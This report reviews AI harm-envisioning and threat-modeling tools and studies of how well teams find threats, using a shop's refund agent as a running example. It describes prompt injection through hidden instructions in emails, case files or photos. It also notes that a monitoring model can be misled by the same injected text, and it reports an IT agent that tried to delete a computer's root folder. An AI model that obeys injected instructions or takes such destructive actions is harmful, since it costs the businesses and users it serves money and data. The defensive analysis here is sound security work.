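RiskLens builds on two tools that help people imagine harm before launch. One of them, AHA!, makes a table with a row for each group of people an AI system could affect and a column for each way the system could go wrong. Each cell contains an unfinished sentence, which paid participants recruited online and the language model GPT-3 then complete. In one cell for a hiring system, the reader imagines being a qualified applicant whom the system has rejected, and the text ends "you may be harmed because...". AHA! doesn't search for past incidents. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes the aim of such tools as guiding the analysis with realistic examples.

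Buçinca and colleagues collected 4,113 answers for five systems and classed only 7% as nonsense or not really harms. People and GPT-3 tended to give different answers. For a system that moderates online content, online workers averaged 13.9 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3 averaged 12.9, and the two combined averaged 18.5. Some of that gain comes from having about twice as many answers.

Farsight works inside the software where people write prompts for a language model. As someone drafts a prompt, Farsight shows news reports of related AI incidents. It also uses a language model to suggest how people might use the resulting product, whom it could affect and how it could harm them. The user can edit these suggestions in a branching diagram.

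In one part of the study, 28 Google employees listed harms that two AI features might cause, with up to 25 minutes for each. For one feature they used Farsight or a simpler version of it, and for the other they used a written guide based partly on Microsoft's harm framework. On average, they ended up with about four more harms when they used the software, but that count included harms that the language model had written and the participants had merely accepted. Raters didn't find the harms listed with the software any more likely or severe than those listed with the guide.

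Participants also liked the incident reports less than Farsight's other features. For a maths tutor, Farsight showed articles about chatbots making things up, which some participants found too generic. RiskLens was designed to improve this matching, but Tang and colleagues compared it only with a search by wording, so their tests don't show whether a team would do better with RiskLens than with Farsight.

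### ThreatFinderAI: from a drawing to a list of attacks

AHA! and Farsight mostly address harm to people. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool for finding attacks. The user draws a diagram of the system but doesn't need to know which threats apply to each part.

A user of ThreatFinderAI first chooses what most needs protecting, such as the confidentiality of customer data, and then draws the system with ready-made symbols for components such as training data, models and cloud services. The tool recognises the symbols and looks up possible threats in published catalogues, including MITRE ATLAS. The user decides which threats apply. The tool then suggests countermeasures and can estimate financial losses from the user's guesses about how often something will go wrong and how much it will cost.

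To test it, von der Assen and colleagues used a real design for a platform that shares medical data and trains models on it. Four experts first made a threat model without the tool. Two specialised in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science. They found 44 threats. Seven people with no security knowledge then watched a tutorial, learned about the platform and made their own threat models with ThreatFinderAI. The experts checked the results:

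| Participant's degree | Knowledge of AI | Found every relevant threat? |
|---|---|---|
| Data science (two people) | Practical | Both did |
| Software systems (two people) | Theoretical | One did |
| Information systems | Little or none | No |
| Pharmacy | Little or none | Yes |
| Law | Little or none | No |

Four out of seven is a remarkable result for people without security training, but von der Assen and colleagues overstate it when they conclude that participants found all the threats. The pharmacist had trouble working out which parts of the system mattered.

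But the tool's catalogue had 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts had found. A participant who accepted the whole catalogue would have had 100% recall and, if the experts' 44 were the only valid threats, 46% precision. The researchers mention that users still have to throw out less relevant threats, but they don't report how many each participant kept. No one attempted the task without the tool. The experiment shows that untrained people can pick the right threats from a list that contains them, but not how well they can leave out the wrong ones.

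The first step can also mislead a team. In a separate case study, a law firm wanted a language model to draft letters from its customer records and from case files that another company supplied. Its team chose confidentiality as the goal and customer data as the thing to protect, and set the case files aside because they weren't directly critical to the firm. But the model would read those files, and somebody outside the firm could hide an instruction in them. The refund agent's team could make a similar mistake by choosing to protect customer data, which would draw its attention away from the payments.

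### Auspex: a bank's assistant

A language model can also write the threats itself. In *Auspex*, Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025) describe the assistant of that name that they built at JPMorgan Chase. It produces a threat model in minutes, while a manual one can take weeks or months there.

The developers asked the bank's threat modellers how they work and wrote their methods into the model's instructions. A user uploads a diagram, and the model describes the system, picks out its important features and lists the components to examine. The user can correct the text at each stage, which matters because a misread component will affect everything that follows. The user then chooses a role for the model, such as cloud security analyst, and the model lists threats, sorts them by STRIDE type and proposes countermeasures.

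Crossman and colleagues tried Auspex on eight real banking systems and asked the security expert who had modelled each system by hand to judge Auspex's list. All the experts found the descriptions clear, and most thought Auspex improved their work.

They were less happy with the threats themselves. They called 85 of the 246 threats Auspex generated false positives, meaning the threats weren't real or weren't possible, so its precision was 65%. One system was a whole platform, which Auspex wasn't really designed for, and the expert on that system was the most critical. The bank used GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old, so a current model would probably do better.

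The researchers didn't measure Auspex's recall, meaning the share of threats it found. They couldn't use the experts' own threat models as a standard because the experts had written them in such different ways. Auspex could therefore have missed the worst threat in every system, or found everything the experts had found.

The bigger problem for a product team is that experts spotted the 85 false positives. If Auspex gave the refund agent's team 30 threats with the same precision, about 10 would be wrong, and a designer would have to work out which. A false threat often sounds as technical as a real one. The designer might keep "an attacker steals the model from the shop's servers", although the shop rents its model from a supplier, and reject the real threat "an attacker writes instructions in a photo of a broken kettle" because it sounds ridiculous.

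Supporters can reply that a wrong suggestion causes little trouble if somebody checks it. Some Farsight users even found far-fetched ideas helpful, because they led to more realistic ones. This is a good reply when the team only wants inspiration. But if the team will use a drafted list to decide what the developers build, someone, sometimes a specialist, has to be able to reject an item for the right reason.

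### Few agent failures to learn from

Teams can learn from past incidents only if somebody has recorded them, and agents are new. Autonomous agents made up 1% of the products in the RiskLens collection from May 2023 to October 2024, and 18% of those from the following twenty months. Many of the products that now need advice are therefore of a kind that was rare when people recorded the older incidents. OWASP found few recorded incidents even for prompt injection.

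Some of the most instructive failures may never become incidents, so a team that looked only at recorded harm could miss cases like EchoLeak, which has no known victims.

The records are growing quickly, though. Tang and colleagues first collected 346 incidents, then added 1,688 from the next twenty months. Researchers have also begun to sort agent incidents into types, which should make them easier to search. A team doesn't always need an incident that involves an agent. The shop could learn about the risk of a double refund just as well from a case in which ordinary software paid people twice.

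The product description may be harder to fix than the supply of incidents. Neither RiskLens's original eight attributes nor the 13 later ones record which tools a product can call or what it remembers. RiskLens treats "autonomous agent" as a type of technology, so an agent that drafts refunds and one that pays them could get identical attributes and therefore much the same incidents. A team could mention the refund tool in its written description, but that would affect the ranking only through the wording. Someone could add an attribute for the most powerful tool a product can use and see how many points a match on it earned.

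Catalogues of known attacks can fill some of the gap, since ThreatFinderAI can suggest threats that haven't hurt anyone yet. A drafting assistant such as Auspex can also work without a matching incident. Both make the team less dependent on thin records, but they give it less reason to believe that a particular threat is serious than a news report about a real victim would.

### Whether a drafted list stops people thinking

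Several professionals who tried AHA! worried that people would stop judging harm for themselves, as did the designers of the AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit. One professional wondered whether a complete assessment that somebody had copied and pasted was better than a less complete one that had made the team think. Buçinca and colleagues agree that AHA! replaces the problem of imagining harms with the demanding one of reviewing them, and they recommend using it mainly as a second check.

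Wang and colleagues tested how well people identify harms on their own after using the software. Their 42 participants first spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then used Farsight, its simpler version or the written guide on a different product, and finally listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, the 14 people who had used Farsight found 2.4 more harms than before, the 14 who had used the simpler version found 3.0 more, and those who had used the guide found 0.1 fewer. Participants who had used the software also thought more about deliberate misuse.

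So people seem to learn something from a short session with generated examples. But the test came immediately afterwards and can't show what happens to a team that has relied on such software for a year. Raters also judged the additional harms no more likely or severe than the earlier ones, although they agreed so little on both measures that this result is hard to interpret.

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied teams, a setting closer to how product work happens. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a chatbot companion or a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half of the workshops had an AI assistant on the team's online whiteboard. It could give hints, refine ideas, sort notes into groups and find real incidents. It responded only when asked, because testers of an earlier version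 had found its automatic suggestions intrusive and patronising.

Teams with the assistant listed 96 risks for the chatbot, while the other teams listed 80, and outside raters judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible, more probable and more severe. For the kidney system, the totals were 46 and 42, and the raters saw no significant difference on those three measures. The assistant seems to have been most useful on a subject everyone already knew something about. This is a bad sign for security, where product teams need help because they lack the knowledge. However, the assistant ran on GPT-4.1 in the summer of 2025, and a newer model may know more about specialised subjects.

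The teams mostly kept thinking for themselves. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant, and people usually turned to it when they were stuck or running out of time. Many wanted to finish their own ideas before using it. The teams most liked having it do dull work such as sorting notes. They also liked seeing real incidents, such as romance fraud involving chatbot companions, because these made a risk feel concrete.

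Govers and colleagues also noticed that the assistant's risks were mostly about what the model itself might do wrong, while people thought more about society and about effects that build up over time. A team that let the assistant write the whole list would probably miss some of these broader or slower harms. At the shop, the assistant might list wrong refund amounts and invented policies but leave out the customers who stop complaining because nobody answers.

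The assistant also made people more confident, which was less welcome. Those who had used it on the chatbot rated their confidence in assessing risks at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.0. They were also less anxious and more willing to recommend the chatbot to a friend. They had listed more countermeasures, which might make these reactions reasonable, but nobody had built any of them, so the chatbot was as dangerous as before. A manager could likewise approve the refund agent because a long list of countermeasures is reassuring, even if none has been built.

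Experts may also miss a software assistant's mistakes. When Crossman and colleagues asked the bank's specialists to correct Auspex's STRIDE labels, they made practically no changes for seven of the eight systems, even though they had rejected a third of the threats. The labels may have been right, or people who had read through 30 threats may not have looked closely at the labels next to them. Better models could make this inattention worse, because reviewers probably won't stay alert if they find a mistake in every fiftieth line instead of every third.

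A team can compromise by writing its own list first, then looking at real incidents, and only then asking an assistant what the list has missed. This fits what Buçinca and colleagues recommend and what most of the workshop teams wanted to do. It takes longer than going straight to the assistant, and product teams tend to be short of time. One workshop participant noticed that the team became less critical of the assistant's suggestions when it was under pressure. A team that opens the assistant in the last ten minutes of a planning meeting will probably accept most of its suggestions.

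## How many threats untrained people find with each method

Researchers have measured how many threats people find with several of these methods, but only on conventional systems such as a drone, a digital newspaper and a home monitoring system, not on AI agents. Many of the participants were computing students. Where researchers could estimate how many valid threats the teams missed, most teams had missed more than half.

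### Breadth, consistency and false alarms

The largest comparison, described in *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018), comes from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. More than 250 people tried the Security Cards, personae non gratae and a light version of STRIDE. Many were beginners in software or security, and others were working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either an aircraft maintenance app or a drone, then learned a second method and applied it to the other system. The researchers compared the results with a list of threats that professionals had identified.

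The results cover 13 teams with STRIDE, 23 with the cards and 17 with personas:

- **Security Cards** turned up the most types of threat, but the teams differed a lot in what they found. Shevchenko and colleagues, who reviewed this work, add that the cards led to many false positives.
- **Personas** led to a narrower range of threats, with few false positives. The persona teams were also the most consistent.
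- **STRIDE** results varied greatly from team to team.

Teams did not report more than half of the valid threats with any method, and with some methods they missed certain types of threat entirely.

The wide range of threats found with the cards seems to be the combined result of 23 teams, and one team can't expect to match it. Suppose each team has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a certain type of threat. With 23 teams, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them notices it, and with 13 teams the chance is 75%. Some of the cards' lead over STRIDE may therefore come from the larger number of teams. The shop has only one team, so it should care more about what a single team is likely to find, which is hard to predict with the cards.

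The false positives may make the cards look worse than they are. Mead acknowledges that threats missing from the professionals' list could be "just unusual", and the designers of the cards wanted people to have unusual ideas. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) describes another way to judge a threat model, by counting how many of an application's deliberate flaws it covers. The paper compares software tools this way, but the method could work for people too. The count would still miss good ideas that go beyond the planted flaws.

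Mead and colleagues combined the methods, hoping to get both breadth and consistency. In their hybrid, a team brainstorms with the cards, describes the attackers it has thought of, drops the unlikely ones and writes out what the others would do. The instructions call for users, developers and cybersecurity experts in the same session, so a team without an expert can't follow them as written. Shevchenko and colleagues describe the study of the hybrid as inconclusive.

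The institute also tried using more people to make up for how narrow personas are. In a follow-up, 108 students in teams of three or four invented attackers for the drone, and the researchers merged the results into a new set of personas. This could work well at a large company, but the shop can't assign thirty teams to the task.

### How much STRIDE teams overlook

Scandariato and colleagues give exact figures for STRIDE. Over three years, they studied 57 master's students in computer science who had all taken an introductory security course. Their main results come from the first two years, when 41 students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. The students attended lectures on STRIDE, started the task in a four-hour lab session and had about ten days to finish it at home. Two experts marked the reports and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the threats.

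The average team reported 21.1 valid threats and 4.9 invalid ones, and missed 38.7. These averages give:

- Precision = 21.1 ÷ (21.1 + 4.9) = 21.1 ÷ 26.0 = 0.81
- Recall = 21.1 ÷ (21.1 + 38.7) = 21.1 ÷ 59.8 = 0.35

Scandariato and colleagues report a recall of 0.36 because they calculated it for each team and then averaged the ten results.

Even that average overstates what a typical team finds, because one team raised it by finding 53 of 55 valid threats. Another team found 8 of 60, and five of the ten teams found a quarter or less.

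The experts counted a threat as missed if it applied to the system and appeared in the standard book's threat trees, which the students had to use. There was no threat that every team missed. The researchers had the impression that the number of possibilities overwhelmed the teams. Denial of service, for example, has 20 endpoints in the trees, and the students missed almost three times as many of these threats as they found.

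People can have a good list in front of them and still overlook most of it. The people who tried ThreatFinderAI did better, probably because selecting a threat from a catalogue is quicker than describing how each attack would work, as the students had to do.

The students needed an average of 33 minutes of work to find one valid threat, a rate of 1.8 threats an hour. The rate drops to 0.9 an hour if it includes the time they spent writing up the threats. Teams that worked longer didn't find more.

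The students also didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. They rated the steps of STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty, and they seemed overconfident to the researchers in discussions at the final exams. This evidence is weaker than the counts, because nobody asked the students directly how complete they thought their lists were. But teams that rated finding threats as harder did tend to find more.

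In the third year, 16 other students analysed a version of the system with logins and access controls. Their diagrams were about three times as large, and their results were slightly worse. The students found 0.5 valid threats an hour, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

An analysis that misses two-thirds of the threats can still improve a design. When the third-year students wrote security requirements for logins and permissions before using STRIDE, every team assumed that users would log in somehow, although the assignment had asked them to address this. After the analysis, the teams required passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and ways for customers to verify the publisher's identity. The researchers call these observations preliminary, and the students might have done better on a second attempt anyway. Still, the observations support Shostack's argument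 that an incomplete analysis can be much better than none.

### Why precision varies so much

About four in five of the threats those students reported were valid, but other students using STRIDE did much worse. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) asked 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, to analyse a home monitoring system in about two hours. Some pairs went through their diagram one element at a time, and others one interaction at a time, such as a sensor sending a reading to the device that controls the house.

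The average precision was 0.40 for the first group and 0.43 for the second. Pairs in the first group found 2.5 valid threats an hour and pairs in the second found 3.57, or about 1.3 and 1.8 per person. Neither difference was statistically significant. Mbaka and Tuma didn't measure recall. In the original experiment, larger teams with more time reached a precision of about 0.6.

Some scores were low because the students had to explain how each threat could happen, and a threat without a proper explanation counted as wrong. One pair handed in 70 threats and got credit for 7. At least one team in each group listed many threats without explaining them, despite repeated warnings. Two pairs found no valid threats.

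How the threats were marked made an even bigger difference in an industrial study. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues) describes two teams of security-trained staff at a truck maker. One team reported 12 valid threats and 15 others that were mostly too vague to judge. For example, it wrote "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked" without saying how. In an earlier paper of the same title, Tuma and colleagues (2019) left out the vague threats when calculating the team's precision, which came to 100%. In the later paper they counted all 15 as mistakes, and the team's precision fell to 44%.

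This matters for product managers because they are likely to write vague threats. "Someone could trick the agent into paying" is true of the refund agent, but a strict marker would reject it, and a developer wouldn't know what to change. A team can avoid much of this problem by stating in each threat who does what, and through which part of the product.

### What security expertise adds

The industrial study also compared people with and without security expertise. Six of the seven participants at the truck maker were security experts or had security training. Of the eight people from the second company, which works on self-driving vehicles, seven called themselves security novices and one reported no security background. Two of the eight were students who only observed.

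Each company had one team use STRIDE and another use eSTRIDE, in which a team first marks what most needs protecting and then follows it through the diagram. The teams found the following:

| Team | Valid threats | Invalid threats | Precision | High-priority threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker, STRIDE | 12 | 15 | 44% | 4 |
| Truck maker, eSTRIDE | 13 | 0 | 100% | 8 |
| Novices, STRIDE | 40 | 12 | 77% | 6 |
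| Novices, eSTRIDE | 32 | 14 | 70% | 15 |

The novices found nearly six valid threats an hour and the truck maker's staff found about three. Tuma and colleagues conclude that expertise had a small effect on the quality of the analysis. This is encouraging for teams without security training, but the comparison is loose because the two companies analysed different systems, and the novices had longer sessions and more training. The novices also spent less time discussing whether an attack was feasible, which partly explains their speed.

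Expertise had more effect on which threats the teams found. With STRIDE, 33% of the valid threats at the truck maker were high-priority, compared with 15% among the novices. With eSTRIDE, the shares were 62% and 47%. The novices found more high-priority threats in total but were bad at recognising them. The researchers agreed with only 32% of the priorities the novice STRIDE team assigned, compared with 73% at the truck maker, and lowered half of the novices' ratings. The novices also reported no threats under elevation of privilege.

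A product team with the same weakness could spend its budget on the wrong problems. The shop might identify both payment key theft and slowed agent replies as threats, then fix the slow replies first because customers complain about them.

The overlap between teams in the study by Tuma and colleagues gives a rough idea of recall, which the study didn't measure. One novice team found 32 valid threats and the other found 40, with 14 in common. The first team therefore found 35% of the second team's threats, and the second found 44% of the first team's. At the truck maker, the shares were 46% and 50%. Each team missed at least half of what the other team found in the same system. These shares differ from true recall because obvious threats that everybody finds increase the overlap, while the difference between STRIDE and eSTRIDE probably reduces it.

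In both companies, the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the STRIDE team. Only two teams used each technique, and some of the researchers had invented eSTRIDE, so the result needs confirmation. For the refund agent, a team using eSTRIDE would start with the money and follow it through the diagram, which most product managers could do with a developer's help.

The researchers suggest that a small company could let novices do the analysis and hire an expert to check the results. Many of the novices' mistakes were duplicates, which an expert could remove quickly, but the expert would still have to look for threats the novices had missed.

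### What people learn from a card game or a diagram

A classroom experiment with OWASP Cornucopia measured learning rather than the number of threats people found. In *Effectiveness of Using Card Games to Teach Threat Modeling*, Thompson and Takabi (2016) randomly divided students in a security-related course into two groups. Over two years, 33 students played the game with an e-commerce case study, and 34 discussed the same case without the cards. Everyone took a 16-question quiz just before the exercise and again a week after it.

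Scores hardly changed:

| Group | Year | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card players | 2015 | 8.53 | 8.65 | +0.12 |
| Discussion | 2015 | 9.73 | 9.87 | +0.14 |
| Card players | 2016 | 9.25 | 9.31 | +0.06 |
| Discussion | 2016 | 9.16 | 9.37 | +0.21 |

In both years, the discussion groups gained slightly more overall than the players. Thompson and Takabi still consider the game effective because the players improved on several individual questions, but with so few players and 16 questions, some scores would go up by chance.

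The students' comments may be more useful to a product team. Both groups found the exercise hard to understand, and the card players were even slower to start because they also had to learn the rules. They had questions about the threats on the cards too, although everyone had read OWASP's guides to common security risks a week earlier. A product manager usually wouldn't have done that reading before playing.

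The experiment doesn't show that Cornucopia fails at its main purpose, which is to help a team find problems in its own product. A team could find a serious flaw in an hour without anyone scoring higher on a general security quiz. Both groups also wrote security requirements for the case study, and comparing those lists would have been a better test of the game.

There is better news about diagrams. Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *Empirical assessment of the perception of graphical threat model acceptability*, worked with 38 bachelor's students from fields such as political science and public administration. They had studied cybersecurity for about two months and could do some basic programming. After a two-hour lecture, they read news articles about attacks on Revolut, 23andMe and Dropbox and drew each attack with a different method:

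- An **attack-defence tree** is an attack tree with countermeasures added.
- An **attack graph** shows the states that a system passes through during an attack and the actions that lead from one to the next.
- A **CORAS diagram** has separate symbols for things such as the source of a risk, the vulnerability, the incident and whatever suffers damage.

The researchers judged the three kinds of diagram about equally good for analysing and explaining an attack. The students made more errors when constructing attack graphs, which some confused with trees, and considered the graphs less useful. This may be partly because only the other two methods had their own drawing tools.

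The study suggests that a product manager could learn to draw an attack tree, or correct a colleague's, after a short lesson. But the students had already read in the articles how the attacks happened, so they didn't have to work that out themselves. Those who agreed to take part were probably also stronger students than average, with an average course grade of 66.4%, compared with 44.9% for their classmates.

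### Checking threats with a diagram or a language model

A team with a list of threats, perhaps from an assistant such as Auspex, still has to decide which are real. In *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, Mbaka and Tuma (2024) ran a pilot of this task with 41 master's students to prepare for an experiment with practitioners. The students read about two common activities, updating code on GitHub and starting a program on Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers. They then judged which of ten threats for each activity were real. Half of the threats were bogus.

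One group had a data flow diagram, another could ask GPT-3.5 for advice, a third had both and a fourth had neither. The last column follows from the averages in the other two:

| Help | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Bogus threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgments, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
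| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Someone who guessed would get 10 out of 20, so the students with both kinds of help did hardly better than chance. Those with only the language model recognised nearly all the real threats, but they also accepted almost half of the bogus ones. Overall, they judged about as well as the students who had no help.

All the students with access to GPT-3.5 accepted its first answer. A current model would probably give better advice, but that wouldn't stop students from accepting its first answer.

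The diagram didn't help either, which suggests that a team may not need one. But the students were checking threats that somebody else had described, and a diagram may be more useful for finding threats. Each group also had only about ten students, so the order in the table could easily change in a larger experiment.

### What carries over to product managers

Most of these participants knew more about software or security than a typical product manager. Scandariato's students had taken courses in security and software design, and they still missed most of the threats on a list they could consult. Product managers would probably do no better on technical threats, such as an attacker reading data from an unencrypted connection.

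Product managers also have much less time than the students had. At the students' rate of 1.8 valid threats per hour of work, four people in a one-hour meeting would find about seven. If they wrote each one up as carefully as the students did, they would find three or four. They might work faster than this at first, since the obvious threats are probably quick to find, but an hour is far too short for a complete analysis of the refund agent.

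On the other hand, the students knew the newspaper system only from a document of about 50 pages, whereas a product team knows its own product. The novices at the vehicle company also knew their product well, and more than 70% of the threats they reported were valid. A product manager who knows that the shop's $100 limit applies to each refund separately has a good chance of thinking of Rita's twelve broken lamps, which a security student might miss. None of the experiments tested product knowledge and security knowledge separately, so they can't show how far one makes up for a lack of the other.

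They also can't show how much a method adds to ordinary conversation. Only the Cornucopia experiment had a group that discussed the same system without a method, and it compared quiz scores rather than threats found. A team that finds a third of the threats with STRIDE might have found a quarter, or almost none, by talking for the same amount of time.

The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what the shop's team would achieve. The low recall is more likely to carry over, because it appeared across different methods and systems, and among people with more preparation than a product team usually gets. A team should assume its list is incomplete, even if the exercise felt easy.

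The choice between cards and personas depends partly on who will read the results. Cards may turn up unusual threats but produce more false alarms, so they suit a team with a specialist who can spend an hour removing them from the list. A team without a specialist may do better with several personas, which produce fewer false alarms, as long as it remembers that the results cover a narrow range of threats.

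With either method, the shop would probably find more threats by asking a second group to do the exercise separately than by giving the first group another hour. The STRIDE teams that worked longer didn't find more threats, but at the vehicle company the second team added 18 valid threats to the first team's 40.

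## What teams building agents notice, and what they act on

Most of those experiments ended when the participants handed in their lists of threats, so they can't show whether a company would have fixed anything. A threat that is found but not fixed can do as much damage as one that nobody found. Interviews with people who build agents give a better idea of what happens after a threat is found, although they depend on what people remember and are willing to say.

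### Thirty-five developers at IBM

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams who had all helped build an agent and worked on its risks. The agents did jobs such as customer support, IT maintenance and banking. Most participants were software developers, AI engineers or research scientists, and none had the title of product manager or designer.

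The study had four parts:

1. **Questionnaire.** Before the interview, each developer described the product and picked the three most worrying of eight principles, such as accountability, fairness, or privacy and security. The developer then rated how relevant certain risks were to the product. These risks came from the AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of AI risks, and the researchers had sorted them by principle.
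2. **Discussion.** For each of the three principles, the interviewer asked about the last time the team had discussed a related risk, and whether the risk arose because the product was an agent.
3. **Ranking.** The researchers randomly chose five of the risks that the developer had rated as relevant. The developer ranked them by importance on an online whiteboard and explained the order.
4. **Bow-tie analysis.** The developer picked a risk that the team had tried to reduce and put it in the middle of a diagram. The causes went on the left, with "preventive controls" that might stop them. The consequences went on the right, with "protective controls" that might limit the damage.

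### What the developers raised

Lee and colleagues counted how many developers raised each kind of risk:

| Risk | Developers, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of sensitive information | 14 |
| Attacks on the agent's tools and data | 10 |
| The agent violating its own policies | 8 |
| Behaviour that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
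| Unclear responsibility for the agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors that build up from one part to the next | 7 |
| Delays that build up in the same way | 4 |
| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

Developers usually write an agent's policies into its instructions, but one pointed out that the agent can still break them. The row on attacks also covers accidents with tools. For example, a cybersecurity team caught one IT agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other files and folders. Prompt injection has no row of its own, although some developers mentioned it, including one whose agent handled bank transactions.

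The table's figures of 40% for leaks and 9% for unauthorised use can't be read as detection rates, because the researchers had no list of the risks that each product really had. They had also recruited people who already worked on agent risks, and the questionnaire had just shown these people a list of risks, both of which probably raised the counts.

The developers' choice of principles may have lowered some of these numbers. According to the study's participant table, 24 developers chose performance and testing, 18 chose privacy and security, and only 2 chose fairness. So the interviewer had no planned question about privacy and security for the other 17, some of whom might have discussed leaks at length if asked.

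Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. The choice of principles supports this, because only three developers picked the one on human, social and environmental wellbeing, which covers jobs. The ranking exercise adds very little evidence, because developers rated only the risks under their own three principles, and the effect on jobs came up in just one person's set of five. The others were not asked to rank it, although they may have considered it unimportant.

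### How they decided what mattered

The developers mostly ranked risks by their expected effect on the product. Fourteen considered whether a risk would make the agent worse at its task, and 13 whether it would put users off. Twelve thought about how bad a failure would be once the agent was in use, 11 about breaking regulations, and 9 about what clients or the business wanted at the time.

This way of ranking can still protect people. A developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards took invented answers very seriously, because mistakes could cost users a lot of money and break the rules. Another ranked leaks of personal data to outside tools near the top because clients always worried about them. But this kind of ranking has no obvious place for a harm that doesn't hurt the company. One developer ranked the danger of exploiting users' trust low because they saw it as an issue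 for much later in the product's road map.

Developers also considered how well they could already deal with a risk. Fourteen worried less if they trusted the model and the software around it. A risk could become a higher priority if nobody knew how to reduce it. This is sensible, since a team can deal with a familiar problem later, but a developer who misjudges how robust the agent is will also set the wrong priorities.

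At the shop, this kind of ranking would favour the double refund, which loses money and shows up in the accounts. Customers being unable to reach a person would probably come last, because it costs the shop little at first and many of those customers will give up.

### What stopped them from acting

The most common obstacle was engineering work, which 22 of the 35 developers mentioned. Each control adds complexity to an already complicated system, and somebody has to maintain it as models and attacks change. Twelve said controls could make the agent perform worse, 10 said the work competed with business priorities, and 9 said they were short of time. Six mentioned the cost of running extra checks.

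Fifteen developers described risks they weren't responsible for. An agent often depends on tools from several teams, and one developer found that another team's tool had introduced a vulnerability. Fixing it was not a priority for the other team, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. Another developer promised to make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible but considered any remaining problem the organisation's responsibility.

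Even developers with time and authority often lacked a good solution. Ten struggled to assess risks, for instance because nobody could say what a correct answer would look like. Thirteen said mature controls didn't exist yet. One team had settled for a disclaimer telling users the agent might be wrong, which its developer called "a crappy solution".

Research may not be much help to teams building agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that academics rarely study the security mechanisms companies deploy, and that companies don't deploy the ones academics prefer.

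### Why the controls made products less agentic

An agent is useful because it can choose its own steps, use many tools and deal with situations that nobody planned for. This freedom also lets it cause unforeseen harm, so the obvious control is to limit that freedom. Fifteen developers restricted the agent to predetermined steps, responses or formats. Eight limited its tools or how it could use them, seven made it wait for a person's approval or corrections, and five gave it easier tasks.

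One team replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries. The agent could handle more kinds of question, but its behaviour was harder to repeat. The team later turned it into a predefined workflow and gave up much of the flexibility it had wanted. Another developer said that an agent loses value the more a team limits its tools, and wondered how much freedom to give users without letting them "shoot themselves in the foot".

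Some controls restrict the agent less. Developers kept traces of its actions, for example, or made the actions reversible. Fourteen developers checked the agent's work before anything else relied on it, often with a second model. But 17 worried that their controls were inconsistent, because many of the controls also ran on language models. A second model that judges whether the first has obeyed a hidden instruction has to read much the same text, and may be misled by the instruction too.

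*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from other companies, based on interviews about 20 agents and a survey of people responsible for 86 agents in use or on trial. In the survey, 68% of agents took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 agents in the interviews followed a structured workflow. The teams put quality and correctness ahead of security and relied on the agent's design to keep it safe, for instance by letting it read data but not change it.

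The two studies are not entirely independent, since some of Pan's co-authors also work at IBM. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, and models have improved so much since then that teams may now allow more steps. Still, their findings help explain why a team might want a less agentic product. Lee and colleagues treat the loss of freedom as a problem that better tools should solve, but many of the teams Pan and colleagues studied chose simple designs because they were reliable. If the shop finds that a fixed rule can handle most of its refunds, it loses very little by not using an agent for them.

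### A bow-tie for the refund agent

Bow-tie analysis is common in aviation safety. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, explains that the diagram should make sense from left to right, with causes leading to an event and the event leading to its outcomes. The event in the middle has to be specific. Australian guidance on military aviation, DASA's *Chapter 14 Annex D*, warns that a vague one makes the whole diagram confusing. "The refund agent fails" would be too vague, but the shop could use "the agent requests a refund that the shop doesn't owe":

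| Cause | Preventive control | Event | Protective control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An email contains a hidden instruction | A filter looks for suspicious text | | The payment software pays only after the warehouse scans a return, and only once per order | The shop loses money |
| A false note says that a customer needs no proof | Only employees can record an exemption | **The agent requests a refund that the shop doesn't owe** | The software limits total refunds per day and alerts an employee | Other people copy the trick |
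| The payment company confirms a refund too late | The software checks the first request before sending another | | The shop keeps the email and a record of the agent's steps | The shop wrongly accuses an honest customer of fraud |

Any cause on the left can lead to any consequence on the right, so a cause and a consequence in the same row aren't a pair. The diagram can include both attacks and accidents, because a hidden instruction and a payment delay can lead to the same event.

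A team can use the two sides to check what a control does. Developers often give an agent "scoped credentials", which allow access only to the systems its task requires. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that these limit the damage but don't prevent an injected instruction from steering the agent. They therefore belong on the right. If the shop's team puts them on the left, it may think it has stopped the attack when it has only limited the damage.

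Human approval is also on the right here, because the employee sees the request after the agent has made it. If the event were "the shop pays a refund it doesn't owe", approval and the warehouse scan would both move to the left. Either version works, but the team has to choose one and keep to it.

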